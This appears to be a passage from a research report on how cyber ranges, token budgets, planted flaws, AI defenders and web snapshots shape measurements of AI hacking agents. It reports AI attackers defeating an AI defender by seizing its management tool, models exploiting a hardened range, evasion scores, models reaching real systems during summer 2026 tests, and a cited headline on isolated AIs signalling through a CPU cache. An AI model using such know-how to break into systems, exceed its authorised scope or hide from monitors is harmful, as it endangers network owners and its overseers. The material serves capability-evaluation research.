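Giving the agent hints is one way to find out why it gets stuck. Liu and colleagues ran six agents at three levels of help. With no hints, an agent received only the address of the web application or the network's entry points. The next level added the locations of the flaws in the web application, or a map of the network. The highest level added the type of each web flaw, or details of specific weaknesses in the network. The table shows results for GPT-5.5, the strongest agent, as an average over three attempts and as the share of targets solved in at least one of them.

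| Help given | Web flaws: average | Web flaws: any of three | Network machines: average | Network machines: any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Locations of flaws, or network map | 32.1% | 47.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% |
| Also types of flaw, or specific weaknesses | 33.0% | 43.6% | 46.3% | 68.3% |

The network percentages, including GPT-5.5's 31.7%, are shares of machines, not of whole networks. Without hints, the other five agents averaged 3 to 15% on the web applications and 6 to 15% on the networks.

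GPT-5.5 could carry out many more attacks than it could find for itself. On the web applications, its average doubled when it was told where to look, and also telling it the type of flaw added almost nothing. Its main difficulty there was exploration, as it found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the front page (such as a login and a click) but only 11% of those six away. In the networks, a map barely helped, while details of specific weaknesses raised the average by 14 points.

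An attacker may already have some of this information, for instance from a leaked network diagram or a former employee. The score without hints would then be too low for that attacker. Reporting scores both with and without hints gives readers a range, although real inside knowledge is rarely as accurate as a hint from the person who built the network.

Results also varied between attempts. Over three attempts without hints, GPT-5.5 found 31 different web flaws, but it found only 17 of them more than once. In one network attempt, it used a standard attack tool against a vulnerable message server and failed, but in another it wrote its own attack program and took over the machine.

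The two-hour limit may also have affected the scores. GLM-5.1's network runs averaged 111 minutes, compared with 85 minutes for GPT-5.5. Many of GLM-5.1's runs probably ran out of time, in which case its score partly reflects how fast its provider's servers responded.

Some tests called "cyber ranges" are much smaller. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes ten container-based ranges with 14 challenges, some of them from public collections of practice machines. In one, the agent breaks into a WordPress site by guessing a password and then gains full control of the server. This takes several steps, but the listed techniques do not include moving from one machine to another. Hobbyists also often publish solutions to practice machines. A claim that an agent solved a cyber range therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many machines the agent had to cross and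 whether solutions were public.

### How the computing budget changes the score

A long attack produces far more text than a model can read at once, so AISI's control program replaces older parts of this text with a summary. This lets a run continue for tens of millions of tokens, but the summary may omit a detail that matters later.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester with a limit of 10 million tokens would have recorded no complete attacks by Mythos Preview. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would not have made up for one run of 100 million, because each new run has to start the attack again.

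On shorter tasks, the success rate rises more smoothly with the token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a little over 5 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5 points would require another 50 million tokens.

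The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task (in a human expert's working time) that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in AISI's set in May took 12 hours, so the higher figure may be partly extrapolated. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

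This happens partly because the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. AISI still kept the 2.5-million-token limit for its long-running trend, because without it recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. A low limit is useful for comparing models over time, but the scores are a poor estimate of the most an attacker could do.

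Testers can check whether a token limit was high enough by seeing whether the agent was still improving when it reached the limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* treats progress as flat if it is slower than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Of five models tested on The Last Ones, only the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off by 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have reached the limit of its ability early on, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average. The other three were still improving, so their scores are minimum estimates. All of these agents also learned whether they had completed the task, which a real intruder may not.

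Attackers can afford budgets of this size. A 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If three in ten $85 runs succeeded, each success would cost about $283, for an attack that AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro costs far less per run, but it didn't get as far through The Last Ones as Sonnet 4.5, and a low price per run doesn't help an attacker if no run succeeds.

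### What real software preserves

Real software makes the individual machines in a range realistic, including how their programs handle malformed requests and what error messages they return. An agent can use an error message to work out which version of a program is running, or to see that an attack has partly succeeded and needs adjusting, even if no test designer foresaw it.

GPT-5.5's discovery in ComfyUI is good evidence that this realism matters, because the flaw was in the actual program and so also existed outside the test. The attack program GPT-5.5 wrote for the message server is similar evidence, since a scripted imitation might have rejected any attack its author had not expected. A successful attack on a range should therefore carry over fairly well to another machine with the same software, version and settings, if nothing else blocks it.

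The network as a whole is less realistic, partly because it is small. If an agent needs ten commands to rule out a machine, it could check 50 machines in 500 steps. That is more than any AgentCyberRange network contains, but only 1% of the machines at a company with 5,000. Even in networks of about 20 machines, agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. But a larger company also has more machines on which somebody may have made a mistake, and an attacker may need only one of them.

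Clutter can also make a real network both harder and easier to attack than a range. A range's wiki may hold a few pages and one working password, whereas a real company's may hold thousands of pages and dozens of passwords, most of them out of date. An agent in the real network would have to search longer and try more logins that fail. But it might also find a password that nobody remembered to change, which gives access to a system that no range designer would have thought to connect.

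Real networks are also old, and they contain servers that administrators are afraid to restart, accounts of former employees and settings that were changed to fix an urgent problem. These can break an attack that works on a clean installation, but they can also give an attacker a way in. It is unclear which effect is stronger for AI agents, and the answer may differ between companies.

Designers could measure part of this directly by adding several hundred ordinary machines to an existing range, running the same agents again with the same budget, and seeing how far the scores fall. Containers would make this fairly cheap. The effects of age are harder to add, because designers would have to invent years of accidents or copy them from a real company, which would also copy its passwords and private documents.

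## Planted weaknesses and missing defenders

The designers of most cyber ranges leave at least one way through the network, and nobody interferes while the agent looks for it. A real company may have no weakness that the agent can exploit, and its staff may notice the attack and shut it down. Range scores could therefore overstate the danger. Researchers have begun to check this by giving agents real software with no planted weakness, adding AI defenders to ranges, and building a hardened network with no intended route through it (AISI's Zero Energy range).

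### What a planted weakness gives away

Test designers plant weaknesses partly to make scoring easier. If a designer adds 20 weaknesses to a program and the agent finds 15, its success rate is 75%. Nobody knows how many weaknesses an ordinary program contains, so an agent that finds 15 may have found most of them or very few.

But planting also guarantees that a solution exists. Suppose an agent breaks into 80% of ranges, each with one planted route. If only 40% of real networks have a route about as easy, and the rest have nothing within the agent's reach, it would break into 32% of real networks. The guarantee may also affect how long the agent keeps trying. An agent that assumes a solution exists still has reason to continue after fifty failures, while on a real network there may be no route to find.

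A planted flaw can also stand out, because the designer may have left one old program on an otherwise up-to-date machine or written a few lines of code in a different style from the rest. Language models might spot some planted flaws from memory. A model that remembers WordPress's public source code could notice that the safety check Liu and colleagues removed is missing, even if it could not find a flaw that WordPress's own programmers had overlooked.

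Older research on fuzzers suggests that the difference can be large. A fuzzer is a program that looks for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with artificially inserted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many of the inserted bugs but none of the 50 natural, already publicly reported bugs in the same programs. Bundt and colleagues suggest this was because the inserted bugs lay closer to the main path that fuzzers discover through a program. Bugs inserted by newer tools were harder to find than earlier inserted bugs, but still easier than natural ones.

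Fuzzers don't read code the way language models do, so the gap may be smaller for AI agents. But location also affects agents. GPT-5.5 was much worse at finding AgentCyberRange's web flaws when they were far from the front page, so a designer who puts flaws in convenient places would make such an agent look more capable than it is.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested AI systems on both planted and real flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to find and repair weaknesses in open-source software. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11. The systems' success was therefore not limited to planted flaws, but the results don't show how much harder the real ones were to find, because nobody knows how many the software contained and therefore what fraction the systems found.

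Designers can avoid this problem by using real flaws that somebody has already found. CyberGym, a 2025 benchmark from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. In its main task, the agent receives the unrepaired code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. But the description reveals that a flaw exists and roughly what it is, so the task measures an agent's ability to reproduce known flaws more than its ability to discover new ones.

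### FrontierCyber

In a harder test, evaluators give the agent a current product and a goal without knowing whether the goal is achievable. Irregular does this in FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on off-the-shelf software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the challenges have no planted vulnerability or predefined route. To succeed, the agent may have to discover a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty and worked with OpenAI to test two of OpenAI's models.

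| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved, of 226 | 34 (15%) | 86 (38%) |

GPT-6 Astra's successes are much stronger evidence about real software than a solved puzzle would be, because the flaws it found were in products that other people were using. It found a new memory flaw in a widely used open-source database system and used it to run its own code on the server. The flaw was present in several release lines, including the latest version at the time. On an up-to-date mobile device, it found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them.

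The difficulty groups are less convincing. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Designers can judge how well hidden a planted flaw is, but they have to guess the difficulty of an ordinary product from other signs, because it depends on flaws that nobody may have found yet. The Elite group does seem harder than the rest, but it is probably small. If the percentages in the table are shares of challenges solved, it has at most about 30 challenges, which is too few for a score of zero to rule out occasional success.

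A test without planted flaws can still be unrealistic in other ways. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and used it to run code inside the affected process. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which normally confines such code. An attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox in an ordinary installation.

Irregular's other results suggest that agents are improving faster at finding flaws than at avoiding detection. Its Atomic Challenges are 22 narrower tasks in three areas. GPT-6 Astra's average success was 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94%. In evasion, it scored 52%, up from 51%. The set of tasks is small, but if the pattern holds more widely, scores on ranges without defenders will rise faster than agents' success against monitored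 networks.

### What defenders change

Security staff rarely see an intruder directly. Programs on a company's machines and network record logins, connections and newly started software, and a central system searches these records for suspicious patterns and raises an alert when it finds one. Endpoint protection, the security software on an individual machine, may also block suspicious actions automatically. An analyst then decides which alerts are serious and responds, for example by locking an account or disconnecting a machine.

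Monitoring makes no difference to the attacker if nobody acts on the alerts. Automatic blocking does, but an agent can often see that its program failed, change it and try again. Liu and colleagues included such defences on some of their machines and found that AI agents could adapt their attack code to them.

A human or AI responder poses a different sort of obstacle by changing the network while the agent is working. A password the agent stole an hour ago may no longer work, and a machine it controlled may have disappeared. The agent has to notice that its notes are out of date and work out whether it made a mistake or has been detected. It also has to weigh what it could learn from each action against the risk of an alert. Scanning every machine is a sensible first step on an undefended range, but on a monitored network it may end the attack.

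On ranges without alert penalties, such as AISI's The Last Ones, testers could still count the alerts that an agent would have triggered. But an agent with no reason to avoid detection may trigger many alerts even if it could have been careful. A fair test of stealth has to penalize detection and tell the agent about the penalty beforehand.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

Human defenders are expensive to include in dozens of test runs, so some researchers use AI agents instead. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by the same group on "dynamic cyber ranges", where one AI agent attacks a network while another defends it. The defender tightens the network's settings, watches for intrusions and responds as they happen.

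The group originally reported that defenders cut attackers' success *to* between 0 and 55%, depending on the scenario. *Synthetic APTs* restates this as a cut *by* 0–55%. If an attacker always succeeds without a defender, the original version means it succeeds at most 55% of the time with one, while the restated version means it succeeds at least 45% of the time. The original is more plausible, because the group also reported that defenders stopped the attacker completely in several set-ups, which a cut of at most 55% could not do to an attacker that usually succeeded. In either version the effect varied widely between scenarios, so no single correction would turn an undefended score into a defended one.

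*Synthetic APTs* reports 20 experiments on two ranges, one imitating an enterprise network and the other a military one. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five known hacking groups linked to the Russian, Chinese or North Korean state. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model specialised in security. The defender had 30 minutes alone on the network to change passwords, add firewall rules and secure its machines before the attacker arrived. Both then worked until about six hours after the start.

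Balassone and colleagues counted an experiment as a compromise if the attacker gained control of a domain (a group of machines and accounts under common administration) or spread to at least three machines. The attackers achieved this in all ten enterprise experiments, taking over 2 to 12 machines each time. In all ten military experiments, the defender won or the two sides reached a stalemate. This pattern held regardless of which defender was used or which hacking group the attacker imitated.

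Chance can't plausibly explain a split of ten to nothing. But every experiment had a defender, so we can't tell how much the defender contributed to the military result. In the group's earlier work, an unopposed attacker needed about 4 hours to take over an enterprise range completely and about 48 hours for a military one. The attacker in the new experiments had about five and a half hours, so it might have made little progress on the military range even if the defender had done nothing. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer sessions would not have helped, since the attackers had run out of routes and were repeating the same scans. That shows the attackers were stuck, but only runs without a defender could show whether the defender had closed off the routes.

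The enterprise result is easier to interpret because the range had security software and an AI defender with a head start, and the attacker still won every time. In eight of the ten experiments, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the program the defender used to inspect and manage machines, and controlled other machines through it. Security software can therefore both obstruct an attacker and give it a new way into machines, and a range without such software omits both effects.

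AI defenders may also be a poor substitute for a company's staff. They work around the clock, and in a fictional company they can lock accounts without stopping anyone's work. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September that real defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. But experienced analysts may recognise attacks that an AI defender would miss. The group also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since several members work for Alias Robotics, which supplies alias2-mini, and one works for the company that provided the ranges.

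The group recommends AI defenders partly because they can improve along with the attackers, which keeps the test difficult. But changing the defender makes the attackers' progress harder to track. If next year's attacker faces a stronger defender and gets the same score as this year's, readers might think attackers have not improved. Testers could keep one defender unchanged for comparisons over time and add the newest one to estimate current risk.

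### Zero Energy

AISI published the results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security design. The designers tried to follow good defensive practice and, unlike in The Last Ones, did not deliberately leave a route for attackers.

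The network has separate sections for corporate systems, management and research, each with its own directory of users and permissions. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that, among other protections, administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and machines run endpoint protection. The agent began on an attacking machine that could reach the network, but it had no login details. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows machines, which it could prove by recovering the scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the agent no guidance beyond this objective and no internet access.

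AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. As Constantin reported, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, using a version that was not yet public.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that solved the range | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost to solve | – | $429 | $168 |

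GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven of its completed runs, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Eleven successes in eleven runs give a 95% lower bound of about 72% for its success rate on this network, close to the bound for its successor. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of cryptography, network protocols and operating system internals. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. Part of the reason may be that agents in those ranges could follow a planted route and didn't need to do research.

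Zero Energy answers the objection about planting well, because the agents could not have relied on a flaw planted by the designers, or on any hints such a flaw might leave. Two of the three models got through, which shows that a route existed and makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failure more informative. AISI notes, however, that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

But a mistake in the router's settings let the agents disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that the agents in effect started with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore good evidence that they can move from a foothold to control of a well-protected section, but weaker evidence that they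 can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

An accidental mistake is in one respect more realistic than a planted one, since real administrators also get router settings wrong. This one also shows that experts can spend months securing a small network and still miss something important. But it isn't necessarily representative. If all 23 successful runs depended on it, they show how reliably the models could exploit one error, but provide little evidence of how often the models would find a usable error in another company's network.

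The range also lacked some protections that a careful company might have. AISI turned off a Windows feature called virtualization-based security because it did not work well on the range's virtual machines. The feature includes Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in a part of memory that ordinary programs cannot reach. The machines lacked security updates from September onwards, so in November the agents could have exploited flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. They would have had to find these flaws themselves or know about them from training, since they could not look them up.

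These gaps affect decisions as well as accuracy. Under OpenAI's framework, one sign of "critical" capability is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the critical threshold. Such a claim requires only genuine successes, and there are 23, but it is debatable whether a network without these protections counts as hardened.

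Irregular's results show why the meaning of that word matters. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, yet Irregular found that its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true because FrontierCyber's Elite challenges may require the agent to defeat one product that has had years of scrutiny, while a network lets it look for the weakest combination of many products and the connections between them.

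Zero Energy does little to answer the objection that emulated environments lack defenders. Its endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI agent investigated alerts or responded to the attack. AISI says the results therefore don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network.

Leaving out defenders could hide a large difference between models. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of finding and removing the agent in each hour. An agent that needs 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would finish before they found it about 45% of the time. One that needs 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would finish about 11% of the time. Both models have perfect scores on the undefended range, but GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed about four times as often against these defenders. The 5% figure is invented, and a real agent might slow down to avoid detection.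 AISI could measure the effect by adding a team of defenders to Zero Energy and running the same models with and without them.

### More targets and more ways in

A range can also make an agent look weaker than it would be on the internet. Zero Energy has no real users and no cloud systems, although most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage accounts. An agent in the range cannot trick an employee, find a storage folder that someone has made public or break in through a supplier. The network is also small and new. As Thesis9 points out, this gives the agent fewer ways in but also less to search.

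If a company has 30 separate weaknesses and an agent has an independent 5% chance of finding and exploiting each one, the agent has a 79% chance of succeeding with at least one. In practice the chances won't be fully independent, because an agent that lacks some skill may fail on many of the weaknesses for the same reason. Even so, an agent that nearly always fails on a range with one difficult route might do much better on a large network with many weaknesses.

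An attacker on the internet can also move on to another target. If one organisation in a thousand has left a working password exposed, an agent that checks 20,000 organisations should find about 20 such passwords. The same agent could score zero on a range that imitates one careful company. Running many copies of an agent at once is also practical. AISI must have run several copies of GPT-6.2 Astra in parallel, because its twelve runs would not otherwise have fitted into four days.

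The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that simple openings matter. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Attacks like these need far less skill than Zero Energy does. The incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only the systems that agents entered and don't show how many others resisted.

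AISI calls its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' abilities, since better tools, a larger budget or human help might take them further. But the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies. A security team that responds within minutes could push the rate well below what the models achieved on the range, while an exposed password could make an attack far easier than any on the range.

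The NCSC makes a similar distinction. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argues that progress in frontier AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. But according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency also cautions that Zero Energy does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The agency considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those below the government's recommended security standards. It adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks, though detection would help only those who respond before the agent has finished.

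## Recorded web pages in place of the live web

The agents in AISI's Zero Energy range had no internet access, but a web snapshot could have given them some of what an attacker would find online, such as product manuals, reports of known flaws and the names of the people who run a network. The closest evidence on how well snapshots work comes from ordinary web agents, which shop, make bookings and look up facts.

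### Recording and replaying a page

When a browser opens a page, it sends a request to a server, and the server sends back a response. The request has an address, a method (usually GET to fetch data or POST to submit it), headers with details about the browser and the visit, and sometimes a body, such as the contents of a form. Loading a single page can take dozens of these exchanges, because the browser also fetches images and scripts, and the scripts may send more requests.

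*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann et al., 2026) describes a system built at Apple that captures all of this traffic during a browsing session and stores each response under a signature of the request that produced it. Later, with the network cut off, a replay program computes the signature of each new request and returns the stored response if it finds a match. Otherwise the request is a miss.

The hard part is deciding which new requests match recorded ones. For example, the system might record a ferry timetable on Monday at an address that includes the route, the time of the visit and a random session code. If an agent opens the same timetable on Thursday, the time and code will be different, so an exact comparison would find no match. Kar and colleagues therefore remove such changeable details from addresses, headers and form contents before comparing requests. If the strict comparison still fails,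 the program tries looser ones.

Every website arranges its requests differently, so the team also automated the writing of the rules. An AI agent first browses the site while the system records everything. The system then plays the recording back, finds the requests that have no exact match, and compares them with similar recorded requests to see which details changed. It uses those differences to write rules for the site, and it makes up responses to requests that don't affect the page, such as those for visitor statistics. The team kept only the sessions in which the agent completed its task from the recording alone, which left 15,600 recorded environments.

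That filter makes sense for training, which was the purpose of the recordings. In a test it would inflate scores, because every task would be one an agent had already completed, on a site that can be recorded well.

### Where a recording fails

The simplest failure occurs when an agent makes a request that nobody recorded. *TimeWarp* (2026) rejects the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, as a test environment partly because an agent that leaves the archived pages gets an error. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize older benchmarks that stored parts of websites, because agents could not explore and had to follow the route a human annotator had taken.

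A snapshot can also mislead an agent by returning a "not found" error for a page that exists but that nobody opened during recording. On the live web, that error usually means that the page does not exist, so an agent checking whether a company has a staff login page could wrongly conclude that it has none.

Logins fail in replay because the server issues a new code at each login and requires later requests to include it. A replay program can ignore the code and return the recorded account's pages. But if it also ignores the password, any password works, and if it checks the password, it has no recorded response for any but the original. Neither result shows whether the agent found a password that the real site would accept.

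Forms that change something on the server are just as hard to reproduce from recordings. An agent may add a lamp to its shopping basket and receive the recorded confirmation, then open the basket and find it empty, because it was empty during recording. Kar and colleagues had an AI model write new websites for tasks of this kind. *MintAct* (2026) reuses both their recordings and their generated sites, and it also relies on the generated sites for tasks that require the agent to change the site.

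Recorded pages also go out of date. A snapshot from September shows September's prices and lacks every security warning published since. Scripts that build requests as the page runs cause another problem, because they can produce more different requests than anyone could record. An online map, for instance, requests different images for each position and zoom level, and a search box may send a new request with every letter typed.

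Looser matching reduces the number of misses and can work well for ordinary browsing, but it may return the response to a different request. This especially affects offensive agents, which often learn by changing a small detail of a request and watching how the server reacts. For example, an agent might alter an order number to see whether a shop reveals somebody else's order. If the replay program ignores the number when matching requests, the agent gets the original order back and may wrongly conclude that the shop is secure.

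### How a 3% miss rate adds up

A snapshot that answers 97% of requests can still miss at least one request in most runs. If an agent makes 50 requests and each has an independent 3% chance of missing, the chance of a run with no misses is 0.97<sup>50</sup>, or about 22%, and the average number of misses per run is 1.5.

Most misses are harmless, since an agent can usually do without one image or find the same fact elsewhere. If one miss in ten ruins the run, the chance of a fatal miss is 0.3% per request, and about 86% of 50-request runs (0.997<sup>50</sup>) have no fatal misses. An agent that would succeed 60% of the time on the live web would then succeed about 52% of the time on the snapshot. If every miss were fatal, it would succeed 13% of the time.

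Agents that explore more have more chances to hit a gap in the recording. Xue and colleagues found that OpenAI's Operator, the most successful of the six agents they tested, took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, while other agents took about as many as a person. The table compares two hypothetical agents that differ in how many steps they take, assuming that one miss in ten causes the agent to fail the task.

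| | Direct agent | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per run | 50 | 130 |
| Success on the live web | 55% | 65% |
| Runs without a fatal miss | 86% | 68% |
| Success on the snapshot | 47% | 44% |

The exploring agent is better than the other agent on the live web but worse on the snapshot. So although flaws in a test environment usually don't change how agents rank, a flaw that affects one agent more than the other can.

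Real misses also cluster by site. If nobody recorded a site, every request to it fails, but this affects only the runs that need the site. Two snapshots with the same 3% miss rate could therefore spoil very different numbers of runs. Testers would learn more from counting the runs in which the agent failed to get something it needed than from the miss rate.

### Self-hosted copies of websites

Testers can avoid many of these failures by running a website themselves. A self-hosted copy has its own program and database, so it can handle requests that nobody has made before and store the results of the agent's actions. The best-known example is WebArena, a benchmark from 2023. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese article on artificial web environments, WebArena includes a shop, a forum, a content management system and a collaborative software development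 site, along with tools such as a map and an encyclopedia. If the task is to create a code repository, the marking program checks whether a suitable repository now exists on the site, which it could not do with a snapshot.

Like a cyber range, the copy needs resetting after each run. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores a fresh database from a read-only original each time.

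Working copies also make it possible to test logins. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports results for a small web agent on 226 WebArena tasks, first with automatic login and then with a username and password in the instructions. Overall success fell only from 28.8% to 26.1%, but the number of completed tasks fell from 7 to 1 out of 26 on the forum and rose from 14 to 17 out of 56 on the software development site. The numbers are small, but they suggest that having to log in can seriously hinder an agent on one site without hindering it on another.

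The drawback is that the sites take a lot of work to build. WebArena covers only six. *WebHarbor* has 153, but building them took 57 people about five months, even with AI agents writing the code. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai et al., 2026) automated the process further and produced 244 sites.

The program that a copy runs also matters for security tests. WebArena's software development site runs GitLab, a product that many organisations use, so an agent could find a real flaw in it. In *WebHarbor*, AI agents wrote new programs that look and behave like well-known websites, with only the pages and functions that the tasks required. This is simulation rather than emulation, so a security flaw in an imitation shop would not be evidence about the security of the real one. Companies rarely publish the code that runs their websites, so testers can make copies that run the real software mainly for open-source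 and commercially available products.

### Comparing frozen pages with the live web

Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Bench*, ran the same agents on the live web and on stored pages. Their 89 tasks were research problems, such as finding the number of recalls of a class of medical device or tracing a claim to its original source. For each task, they collected pages in advance, typically between 10,000 and 111,000 depending on the type of task.

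The RetroSearch system stores the text of web pages rather than recording and replaying a browser's traffic. When the agent searches, RetroSearch sends the query to a live search service, removes any result it has no stored copy of, and has a language model write new summaries for the rest. The agent then reads the stored text. It can't click, scroll or fill in forms.

Eleven models attempted each task twice on the live web and twice on stored pages. Nine scored lower on the stored pages, and the average fell from about 0.39 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's o3 dropped from 0.51 to 0.46. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning fell the most, from 0.48 to 0.39. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.01 and Gemma 3 gained 0.04. If each model had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least nine of the eleven would have fallen about 3% of the time. But that calculation treats the models' results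 as independent, and they aren't, because all of the models faced the same missing pages.

The models ranked in a broadly similar order in both settings, with the same seven in the lead. Those seven lost 4.4 points on average (out of 100), while the other four lost 1. The larger loss would be expected if better agents more often look for pages that the testers did not think to store, but it could also be chance, given 89 tasks and two attempts. Bosse and colleagues warn that a fixed set of pages may hide unexpected approaches by more capable agents.

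Missing pages can also make a task easier. Testers can predict which pages lead to the right answer and store them, but they can't predict every page that might mislead an agent. The agent can't be misled by a page they left out. Stored pages can also make a task easier because they never go offline or block automated visitors.

These agents usually took only 5 to 15 steps per task. A hacking agent that works for hundreds of steps has far more chances to hit a gap in the recording, so if it depended heavily on the web, it would probably lose at least three or four points.

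Working copies, by contrast, raised scores. *WebHarbor* compares four agents' scores on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites, with their scores on copies of those sites. All four scored higher on the copies, and their order stayed the same. The last two columns show the result of predicting each agent's live score by subtracting the average gap for the other three from its score on the copies.

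| Agent | Copies | Live sites | Predicted live score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 65.5 | −8.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76.4 | 66.4 | 65.3 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.7 | 55.9 | 66.5 | +10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.8 | 52.6 | 51.7 | −0.9 |

The copies ranked these four agents in the right order. The prediction of how well they would do on live sites works for the two Qwen models, which belong to the same family, but is badly off for the other two.

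*WebHarbor* attributes the higher scores on the copies to fewer outdated tasks and access restrictions. In its experiments, website changes had made 22% of WebVoyager tasks outdated, and bot detection blocked about 38% of tasks in the live benchmark Online-Mind2Web. Part of the gap may therefore reflect faults in the live test rather than in the copies. But an attacker's agent also faces bot detection, so a copy without it is easier than the real site.

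### Fixed collections and the search tool

RetroSearch still contacts a live search engine, which an isolated test cannot do, so testers have to supply their own search tool. The quality of that tool has a large effect on scores. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. GPT-5 answered 55.9% correctly with BM25, a traditional method that matches words, and 70.1% with a newer tool that compares meanings. GPT-4.1 rose from 14.6% to 35.4%. The change of search tool moved both scores by much more than freezing the pages did in *Deep Research Bench*.

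If a tester gives an offensive agent a poor search tool, the agent may miss a manual that is in the snapshot. The test would then underestimate what an attacker with a commercial search engine could do. Testers can check for this by giving the agent the right document and measuring how much its score improves.

Chen and colleagues also had to discard some of the 1,266 questions they took from an earlier live-web benchmark. They had o3 look for pages that supported each known answer, and it found no usable evidence for 124 questions. They dropped another 137 because they could not download at least one of the cited pages, and human checkers removed 175 more. The remaining questions all have complete evidence in the collection, so the agent always has a solution to find, as it does when a cyber range contains a planted weakness.

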